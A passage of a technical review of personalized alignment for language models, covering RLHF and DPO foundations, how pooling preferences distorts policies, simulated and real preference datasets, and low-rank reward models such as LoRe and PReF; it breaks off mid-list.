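# Personalized alignment from preference data: low-rank, variational, weight-merging and decoding-time methods

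## Background: preference data, reward models and the effect of pooling users

Personalized alignment adapts a large language model to the preferences of each user. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which developers show people pairs of responses, record which one each person chooses, and push the model towards responses like those chosen. Standard RLHF pools everyone's choices, while personalized methods keep track of who chose what and use that record to fit some part of the system to each person.

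A standard preference record holds a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one was preferred. Personalization also needs the identity of the person who chose. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) uses this difference to separate general from personalized methods. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), large datasets are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons per person for the identity to be useful.

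### How preference training works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A developer starts with a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. The model generates two responses to a prompt $x$, and a human labeler picks one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that assigns a single score to a response $y$ to the prompt $x$. The reward model often begins as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs the score.

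People supply choices, though, and the reward model outputs scores, so the procedure needs an assumption that connects them. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training searches for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimizing

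$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding to them any quantity that depends only on the prompt does not change the result. A reward of 2.3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

The last step trains the language model, in this role known as the policy and written $\pi$, to produce responses with high reward. The developer adds a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from which training began:

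$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The penalty has two purposes. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, so a policy that wanders off can collect high scores for bad responses; and without the penalty the policy tends to shrink to a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution:

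$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The new policy is proportional to the reference policy times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it requires summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, instead rewrites the reward in terms of the policy. $Z(x)$ then cancels out of every comparison, and DPO trains the policy on the choices without a separate reward model.

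### What pooling does

Suppose that many users see the same prompt with a short answer and a long one. Sixty per cent of them always prefer the short answer and forty per cent always prefer the long one. A pooled reward model, one fitted to all their comparisons together, has a single gap $d$ between the two rewards to set. Its loss per comparison is $-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$. That gives

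$$d = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

The model predicts a 60% chance of "short", which exactly matches the share observed in the dataset, but this doesn't describe any actual user, because nobody in this population has a mild preference for short answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives an evenly split example, in which some users want a formal response and others a casual one. The fitted rewards are then roughly equal, so the reward model helps neither group.

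A policy that maximizes the fitted reward gives everybody the short answer, because its fitted reward is 0.41 higher. The same happens with a majority of any size. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51% to 49% split, where the unregularized optimum is still always the majority's answer.

The KL penalty makes the result less extreme, by an amount that depends little on what users want. At the optimum, the odds of a short answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by $\exp(0.41/\beta)$, or $1.5^{1/\beta}$. This gives the following shares of short answers.

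| $\beta$ | Reference model gives 50% short answers | Reference model gives 20% short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

Only the top left cell reproduces the population's 60%. In the right-hand column, the reference model is wordy and the trained policy becomes wordy too. In the bottom row, the policy gives the majority's answer nearly every time. Xiao and colleagues prove that this distortion persists even when the reward model represents the population's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which the policy almost never gives the minority's answer, preference collapse. To correct the distortion, they replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, chosen so that the best policy matches the reward model's shares exactly.

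Matching the shares is a fair aim for a system that has to represent a population, but it does little for individual users. In the example, a policy that gives short answers at random 60% of the time suits $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of requests, which is worse than the 60% it would suit by always giving short answers. To suit every request, the system has to find out which user is asking.

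In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators made opposed choices on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these disagreements, the most frequent cause was the level of detail, present in 38% and 44% of cases respectively. They also trained reward models on these data and found that, on held-out pairs, the gap between the winner's score and the loser's was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Majority voting explains part of this, because it turns a 60/40 split into a single label before training, as if the annotators had been unanimous. But the gap was also similar when the models were trained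 on every individual label.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more than two possible responses, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Borda count depends on how often people prefer a response and hardly at all on how much it matters to them. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value by reading about the grant and 20% gain ten. The information is worth 1.2 units to the average user, but it loses four comparisons out of five, so the fitted reward ranks it lower.

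Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone when the circumstances behind each choice are hidden. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that, with two or more types of user, the ranking by average reward cannot be learned without information about the annotators.

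### Noise within a person, disagreement between people

The example assumed that each user always chose the same way. Real choices are also noisy, and a dataset without user identifiers does not separate this noise from differences between users. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) observes that fitting a single Bradley–Terry model treats those differences as noise around one agreed ranking. This is sometimes correct. If all users have the same slight preference for short answers and choose independently each time, 0.41 is everyone's true reward gap and there is nothing to personalize.

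*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two options determine the overall share for each option but not the source of the disagreement. For example, three populations could all choose "short" 60% of the time for different reasons.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
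| Everyone chooses short with a chance of 60% | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always choose short, 40% always long | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always choose short, 80% do not care and toss a coin | 48% | 40% |

Asking the same person twice distinguishes these cases, which the middle column cannot do. The difference between the rate at which two people disagree and the rate at which one person's two answers differ is exactly half of what Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement. They define this as the variance across people of their average answer, with short coded as +1 and long as −1. To detect the indifferent users in the bottom row directly, a study also has to offer a "no preference" button. The theorem assumes that a person's two answers are independent once that person's leanings are fixed. Someone who remembers the earlier answer and repeats it to be consistent will look more decided than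 they are.

This complicates the evidence on opposed choices. Four different people judged each pair in MultiPref, so their rate of disagreement mixes lasting differences with noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to individual taste because they read the examples and found sensible grounds for choosing either way. Their argument is reasonable, but repeated answers from the same people would be stronger evidence.

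Researchers rarely have people judge the same pair of responses twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two responses to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% for choices they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% for those they had rated "slightly better".

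These numbers put a rough ceiling on the accuracy of any reward model, personalized or not. If we ignore ties and assume that a person picks their usual favourite with the same probability $p$ each time, their two answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. Even a model with perfect knowledge of that person would predict only about 80% of such choices. Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, and pairs with a starker contrast would surely give a higher figure. Still, 75% accuracy on held-out choices may be closer to the best achievable than it looks.

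Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* to argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is salient. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They say developers should ask whether each annotator has stable preferences before fitting a reward model to that person. They concede that many choices between concrete responses are firm, and that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from.

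Ghafouri and colleagues also describe annotators who interpret the same question differently. For example, one reads "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. They consider this a flaw in the survey that should be fixed by rewriting it. That seems right for a pooled reward model, but the flaw matters less for a personalized one, because a person who reads "helpful" the same way every time is predictable.

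### Detecting disagreement without locating it

Distributional preference learning (DPL) is the attempt by Siththaranjan and colleagues to make disagreement visible while still training on pooled data. Their name for anything that affects a choice and is missing from the reward model's input is hidden context, and the annotator's identity is the obvious case. In place of a single score, DPL assigns each response a distribution of scores, meant to cover the range that different hidden contexts would produce. The simpler version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response and models the chance that $a$ beats $b$ as

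$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over a fixed grid of scores. In both, the spread stands for variation in the hidden context and need not shrink as data accumulate, unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty.

The test used a dataset in which one group of comparisons rewards helpfulness and another rewards harmlessness. The measure was $r^2$, the share of variation in scores that the visible text explains. For the mean-and-variance version of DPL, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. DPL thus detected the mixture of criteria without labels showing which group each comparison came from. Its score distributions can also help avoid harmful responses. When responses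 were ranked by a pessimistic score from the low end of the distribution, the grid version preferred the harmful response on 13.4% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts built to trick a chatbot into harmful answers), compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model.

DPL cannot identify which users hold which preferences. Its input is a prompt and a response, so it predicts the same distribution of scores for every user. In the length example, a good fit might give the long answer a wide spread of scores, but the output would not connect a particular user with the high or low end. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection and proposes a model that also takes a user's earlier choices as input. DPL's formula also draws the scores of the two responses independently, so it loses the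 fact that the people who like long answers are the ones who dislike short ones. A wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree, because the DPL paper's definition of hidden context includes noise in a single person's choices.

### Inferring a reward and producing text

Once the data carry names, a personalized system has two jobs. It must infer the user's reward $r_u(x,y)$ from that user's choices, and it must produce text that scores well under it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the goal as a separate policy $\pi_u$ for each user $u$, the one with the highest expected reward for that user. The KL-regularized optimum carries over with one change:

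$$\pi_u(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_u(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In theory, knowing a user's reward is enough to derive the policy for that user. In practice, this would take a separate training run for each user, and much of the work in this field aims to avoid that. Some methods infer only the reward and use other tools to generate the text. Lee and colleagues estimate a user's reward from a few comparisons and pass it either to RLHF or to best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Other methods skip the explicit reward and adapt the language model directly. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division.

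Inferring a user's reward is also easier to check than generating text for that user. To test an inferred reward, a researcher holds back some of the user's recorded choices and counts how many the reward predicts correctly. Newly generated text has no recorded choice attached, and the people who supplied an old dataset's preferences are not available to judge it. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that evaluators therefore rely on automatic judges, which typically come from pooled Bradley–Terry training and tend to favour majority tastes.

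Bose and colleagues also supply the standard terms for the two groups of users a method may serve. Seen users are those whose comparisons helped train the parts of the system that everyone shares. Unseen users arrive later with a handful of comparisons, which the system uses to estimate only the small user-specific part while the shared parts stay fixed. Good results on new prompts from seen users do not guarantee good results for unseen users, and the users of a deployed product would mostly be unseen.

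How small the personal part must be is partly a question of storage. Here many methods rely on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* as a cheap form of fine-tuning. Much of a language model consists of large matrices of numbers. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and trains only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is tiny. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, and LoRA with $r = 4$ adjusts about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. On GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions plus the shared model take up about 354 gigabytes, where a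 hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

A LoRA adapter is small enough to store for every user, but it still has tens of thousands of trainable parameters or more, and a new user may provide only ten comparisons from which to fit them. Personalized methods therefore mostly use LoRA for the shared parts and describe the user by something much smaller. Low-rank reward models such as LoRe use a short vector of user weights, which sets how much each of a few shared reward functions counts. Ideal-point models represent the user as a point in a preference space and score a response higher the closer it lies to that point. Variational methods treat the user as a latent variable, an unobserved vector that an encoder network infers from the user's comparisons, along with a measure of uncertainty. Weight merging represents the user by the proportions in which it averages the parameters of several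 fine-tuned models. Decoding-time methods leave the language model unchanged and represent the user by a correction to the scores of candidate next words during generation.

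## Simulated and real users in the preference datasets

Few datasets contain choices from many people and record who made each one, so researchers often simulate users by fixing a rule for what each user prefers and having a program choose by that rule. Accuracy figures therefore depend heavily on what counts as a user in each dataset.

### Users defined by a rule

The simplest dataset is Pets, which Poddar and colleagues built for their variational method. Its responses are all sentences written by GPT-4, 100 about each of four animals. There are two types of user. Both like birds best and rabbits least, but one type prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs, so they disagree on only one of the six possible pairs of animals. If all six pairs are equally common, a pooled reward model that guesses between dogs and cats still gets 11 out of 12 comparisons right, or 92%. Poddar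 and colleagues therefore also test on a version with only dog–cat pairs, where a single choice is enough to identify the user's type.

Their second dataset, UltraFeedback-P, starts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 pairs of responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user is assigned one of these attributes and always prefers the response that scores higher on it. One version has two users (helpfulness and honesty) and another has all four.

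Poddar and colleagues then removed the pairs on which the two users agreed or had no preference. About 4,000 pairs per user remained, roughly 6% of the original. The two users give opposite answers on all of these pairs, so no pooled reward model can do much better than 50% accuracy. This low baseline results from the filtering, and personalization would have added little on the other 94% of pairs. The four-user version is less extreme. It drops the pairs on which all four users agree, along with each user's own ties, which leaves about 7,500 pairs per user. Two or three users can still give the same answer to a pair, so some answers do little to identify the user.

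Neither dataset tests methods on a new kind of user. A "new" user in UltraFeedback-P belongs to one of the same two or four types as the training users, but answers different questions.

### Users built from other models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted a larger and less tidy population. They took 10,402 open-ended prompts, collected eight responses to each from strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and had ten publicly available reward models score every response. A PersonalLLM user is a weighting of those ten reward models:

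$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{u,b}\,\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y), \qquad w_u \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha).$$

The Dirichlet distribution generates random nonnegative weights that add up to one, and the parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly they spread. When $\alpha$ is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, and the population splits into ten clusters. As $\alpha$ grows, users become more alike.

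If two reward models are drawn at random in proportion to one user's weights, the chance that they are the same model is, on average, $(1+\alpha)/(1+10\alpha)$. This is 92% for $\alpha = 0.01$, 70% for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 55% for $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 10% for equal weights. Bose and colleagues label $\alpha = 0.1$ "near uniform" in their tests of LoRe, but at that setting one or two reward models still hold most of a typical user's weight.

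The recipe can produce any number of users. Bose and colleagues generated 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen users, with 45 comparisons per seen user and nine per unseen user. Each comparison pairs the response the user scores highest with the one the user scores lowest, so the data contain no near-ties and no noise.

Zollo and colleagues compared 1,000 of PersonalLLM's simulated users with 500 simulated by persona prompting, in which a model receives a description of a person and judges on that person's behalf. A majority of the PersonalLLM users preferred the same one of the eight responses on only about half of the prompts. A majority of the personas did so on close to 90%, so persona prompting gave a much more uniform population. Zollo and colleagues also put survey questions to their simulated users and compared the spread of answers with that of the US public. The match scored 0.839, where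 1 is perfect, which was higher than any language model in the survey's original study. The margin is slim, however. For the demographic groups they list, PersonalLLM scores between 0.81 and 0.84, and a small early OpenAI model called ada scores between 0.79 and 0.83. A good match for the population also doesn't show that any single simulated user combines opinions the way a person would. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they present the dataset as an artificial but demanding test bed.

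Low-rank reward models such as LoRe assume that each real person's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions. PersonalLLM's simulated users satisfy this assumption by construction, so success on that dataset is weak evidence that it holds elsewhere.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of simulated users, called Attributes, to test PReF, their low-rank reward model. The dataset has seven attributes (length, formality, humour, elicitation, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence), each with two opposite traits, such as verbose and concise. Each user prefers two traits from different attributes, which gives $21 \times 4 = 84$ users. They had GPT-4o play each user by telling it that it preferred, for example, formal and concise responses.

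All 84 users judged the same 100 pairs, for 8,400 preferences in total. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4o each pair in both orders and averaged the two answers, so a choice that flipped with the order counts as half a vote for each response. They also used the traits to write the responses, so the pairs differ along the same traits as the users. Holding out a fifth of the users and a fifth of the pairs leaves only about 17 users and 20 pairs for the final test.

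### Hired workers and PRISM participants

Reddit TL;DR, a dataset from 2020, records real choices. Each entry holds a Reddit post, two summaries of it and the identifier of the worker who picked one. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 labels and split them evenly into seen and unseen users. These workers had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, far more than a company could ask of a new customer, but the experiments used only 100 or 150 pairs per seen user and 50 per unseen user. Although TL;DR has many labels per person, it covers only a few dozen people and one task.

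According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 real people from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, rated the responses, and described themselves and their preferences in a survey. The researchers steered participants towards values and controversial issues, where they expected people to disagree. But each person supplied little data. Bose and colleagues dropped participants with fewer than six conversations and held back half of the remaining data for testing, which left fewer than four examples for each of 1,286 users.

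### Disagreement and consistency

Personalization can only help if preferences differ between users and each user's preferences are fairly stable. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed that, before comparing methods, researchers measure disagreement between users and the consistency of each user's preferences over time and across similar situations. They call a pair contested if at least one user's choice differs from the others', and highly contested if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority.

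They applied the measures to TL;DR, to a version of PersonalLLM in which eight reward models serve directly as the users, and to P-SOUPS, a simulated dataset whose users hold opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The second-to-last column shows how often the majority's choice matches a user's own, as a range across users.

| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | Match with majority | Consistency |
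|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 1 by construction |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 1 by construction |
| TL;DR | 5 (the busiest workers) | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |

The first measure needs care because having more users makes it more likely that at least one dissents. On 71% of PersonalLLM's pairs, only one or two of the eight users dissent, yet by this measure the dataset looks almost as divided as P-SOUPS. One of its users, a reward model, does differ consistently from the rest, agreeing with the majority on only a third of pairs. Dong and colleagues point out that an average over users can hide poor results for such a user.

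The doubt about TL;DR matters more. Suppose all five workers judged every pair and had identical tastes. On 42% of pairs they found the two summaries equally good and each chose at random, and on the rest each worker chose the worse summary by mistake 3.5% of the time. They would then disagree on 49% of all pairs and split three to two on 27%, as in the table. The figures for the real workers are therefore compatible with no lasting differences between them. The workers probably do differ, but, as with MultiPref, these figures aren't enough to separate taste from noise.

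Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, citing the values of Cronbach's alpha that survey researchers consider desirable. But Cronbach's alpha is a poor fit because it measures how well the items of one questionnaire agree with each other, not how often a person repeats a choice. They are still right that users' inconsistency limits the room for personalization, which they define as the gap between the accuracy of a pooled reward model and the consistency of the users. In TL;DR, the majority already matches each worker's choice more than 80% of the time, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the worker's own vote counts towards the majority. If the workers are about as consistent as the ten ChatGPT users who repeated their choices after three days, there is little or no room for personalization.

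### Overlapping annotation

Annotation overlaps when several people judge the same pair of responses. Without overlap, differences between people are hard to tell from differences between questions. If Ana picks the long answer to a question about tax law and Ben picks the short answer to a question about pasta, they may have different tastes, or the two questions may need answers of different lengths. Having both people judge both pairs removes most of this ambiguity.

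No two PRISM participants judged the same pair of responses, because each participant held their own live conversations. This is a problem for PReF, which arranges the choices in a grid with a row for each user and a column for each pair, and starts training by finding patterns across the rows. With the original PRISM data, every column would hold a single entry. Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed when people do not judge the same pairs, but that may be too strong a claim about methods in general. A reward model takes the text as input, so it can learn from two different pairs that contrast in a similar way, and Bose and colleagues did train LoRe on PRISM's original choices.

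Shenfeld and colleagues built a version of PRISM that keeps real people's prompts and profiles but simulates their choices. They selected 2,262 controversial prompts, took an existing response to each, and had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rewrite it to suit a randomly drawn participant. For each resulting pair, a language model then simulated the choices of 50 participants from their survey answers. This produced about 110,000 choices, or about 3% of all possible combinations of participant and pair. The results that PReF and LoRe report "on PRISM" therefore come from different datasets, and only LoRe's are based on choices the participants made themselves.

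### Community Alignment

Community Alignment, a newer dataset, has real overlap between annotators. To build it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four responses at each turn of a conversation. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compares the dataset with PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
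|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The overlap between annotators comes from conversations that open with a prompt the researchers fixed in advance. In the other conversations, the annotator wrote the opening prompt. The overlap covers only the opening turn, because annotators write every later prompt, but ten or more people responded to each of 2,582 prompts, which gives at least 25,820 overlapping choices, 11% of the dataset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap. MultiPref already had four people judge each pair, so the advance is better described as greater scale combined with a long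 record for each person. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

The design also addresses a weakness in PRISM's responses. People can only reveal a difference in taste if the options differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that preferences varied widely between responses with traditional and secular values, and between responses that stressed security and self-expression. They then sampled responses to the same prompts from 21 language models. On average, a set of four responses sampled independently from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. When they asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%.

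To see whether this affects training, they had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's prompts as a user who consistently held one of these values would. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses barely moved towards that value, with win rates against the untuned model close to chance. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses had win rates of about 70–90%. Because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the outputs, these win rates measure what a model can learn from the candidate responses, not how well it would please real people. Still, the result suggests that PRISM's participants may differ in ways that their recorded choices cannot show.

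Community Alignment uses the varied responses throughout, with Llama's default answer as the fourth option in the opening turn. The researchers designed the options to divide people, so the dataset is good for learning how people differ but is a poor measure of how often they disagree about ordinary chatbot answers.

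## Low-rank reward models: a user as a weighting of shared reward functions

Low-rank reward models assume that people want the same few things in different proportions. One user might care mostly about brevity and a little about warmth, and another mostly about warmth. The reward of user $u$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot R(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{u,b}\,R_b(x,y).$$

All users share the $B$ base functions $R_1,\dots,R_B$, called the reward basis, and the short vector $w_u$ holds the user's weights. Training has to learn both, because nobody specifies in advance what the functions should measure. Three groups published versions of this model in 2025: LoRe (Bose and colleagues), PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues), and the reward-feature model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues).

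### The low-rank assumption

The users' rewards form a table with a row for each user and a column for each possible prompt-response pair. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums reproduce all the others. The formula above holds if and only if the rank is at most $B$.

Bose and colleagues take the idea from collaborative ranking, a technique for recommender systems. Each user compares a few items, such as films, and the system infers a table of how much every user likes every item. With 1,000 users and 10,000 films, the table has 10 million cells. If its rank is 10, ten weights per user and ten scores per film determine every cell, so the system only has to learn 110,000 numbers. A user's own comparisons only have to determine that user's ten weights, because the system learns the film scores from everyone's comparisons together.

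Few users see the same chatbot response, whereas many see the same film. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a limit of 2,048 tokens allow more than $10^{9000}$ texts, so no dataset could fill in a column for each. Low-rank reward models replace the film scores with a neural network that takes any prompt and response and outputs $B$ numbers. The network can score text that nobody has judged, and comparisons of very different texts can help fit the same base function.

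The assumption limits which preferences the model can represent. If $B = 2$ and two users have different tastes, every other user's reward is some weighted sum of theirs. Each user's weights also stay the same for every prompt, so the model can represent a user who wants short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones only if some base function already makes that distinction.

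### How LoRe fits the basis and the weights

LoRe learns the basis and the seen users' weights together, by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. If $D_u$ is the set of comparisons from user $u$, training minimizes

$$\sum_{u} \frac{1}{|D_u|} \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D_u} -\log\sigma\Big(w_u\cdot\big[R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big]\Big),$$

where each user's weights must be nonnegative and add up to one. Dividing by $|D_u|$ gives every user the same influence, however many comparisons they supplied. With $B = 1$ the only permitted weight is 1, and LoRe becomes a pooled reward model.

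In their experiments, Bose and colleagues used an existing, frozen reward model to convert each prompt and response into an embedding $e(x,y)$ of 4,096 numbers. The only shared part that LoRe trains is a matrix $A$ with $B$ rows, so that $R(x,y) = A\,e(x,y)$. They chose $B$ by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50. With ten base functions and 1,000 seen users, LoRe has about 51,000 trainable numbers, compared with 2.4 million for their version of the variational model by Poddar and colleagues.

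For an unseen user, LoRe freezes the basis and minimizes the same loss over that user's weights alone. This is easy because the loss is convex in the weights, so every local minimum is global, and there are only $B$ weights to fit.

The linear form carries over to text generation. Suppose a developer trains one policy $\pi_b$ for each base function, using the KL-regularized objective from the background section. Because the weights add up to one, the best policy for user $u$ is then a weighted product of those policies:

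$$\pi_u(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_{b=1}^{B}\pi_b(y\mid x)^{\,w_{u,b}}.$$

A developer would need $B$ policies instead of one for each user. Bose and colleagues also derive a version of direct preference optimization that trains these policies from the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they test only the reward model.

### What the weights can express

In an example with two shared reward functions, response A scores 0.8 higher than response B on the first and 0.6 lower on the second. For a user with weights $(0.7, 0.3)$, the reward gap is $0.7 \times 0.8 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.38$, so the model predicts a probability of $\sigma(0.38) \approx 59\%$ that the user prefers A. Different weights give different predictions for the same pair.

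| User weights | Reward gap | Chance of preferring A | Allowed in LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 69% | Yes |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.38 | 59% | Yes |
| (0, 1) | −0.60 | 35% | Yes |
| (1.5, −0.5) | 1.50 | 82% | No |
| (−0.7, −0.3) | −0.38 | 41% | No |

LoRe can only take weighted averages of its base functions, so every user's gap lies between −0.6 and 0.8. It can't represent the user in the fourth row, who likes what the first function measures and dislikes what the second measures. PReF and the reward-feature model put no such limits on the weights.

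The constraint matters most for opposite tastes. Suppose the base functions measure brevity and politeness, and two responses are equally polite but differ in brevity by $d$. The shorter response's reward is higher by $w_1 d$, which can't be negative, so no LoRe user with this basis could prefer the longer one. If a third function rewards length, with scores that are the negative of the first function's, the gap becomes $(w_1 - w_3)\,d$, which can have either sign. LoRe can represent users with opposite tastes only if the basis contains both tastes, each as a single function or as a mixture of functions.

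Training can work around this for seen users by learning more extreme base functions. In the example, let the first function be the reward of the user with weights $(1.5, -0.5)$ and keep the second as it was. The difference between A and B is now $(1.5, -0.6)$. The fourth user has weights $(1, 0)$, the second has weights of about $(0.47, 0.53)$, and both gaps are the same as before. In general, if the tastes of a finite group of users vary along $k$ independent directions, $k+1$ base functions are enough, because $k+1$ corners can enclose any finite set of points in $k$ dimensions. The constraint therefore requires at most one extra function, which fits Barreto and colleagues' remark that it "slightly restricts" the model. It could be more limiting for unseen users. Someone more extreme than anybody in the training data falls outside the corners, and LoRe treats that person as a milder user.

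### PReF: factorizing a table of choices

Shenfeld and colleagues start from their table of users and response pairs, in which a 1 or a 0 records each choice. If $W$ holds the user weights and $\Phi$ holds the feature differences of each pair, the model is

$$P = \sigma(W\Phi),$$

where $P$ is the table of choice probabilities and $\sigma$ applies to each cell. Recovering $W$ and $\Phi$ from ones and zeros is logistic matrix factorization.

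Finding either factor would be easy if the other were known. With both unknown, the loss contains their product and has many local minima, so the result depends on where training starts. PReF therefore computes its starting point from the data, in the following steps.

1. Compute a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the table of choices. An SVD writes a table as a sum of simple patterns, each a list of user scores multiplied by a list of pair scores, ordered by how much of the table they explain. PReF keeps the first $B$ patterns and uses them as first guesses for $W$ and $\Phi$.
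2. Train a neural network to predict the guessed $\Phi$ from the text of each pair.
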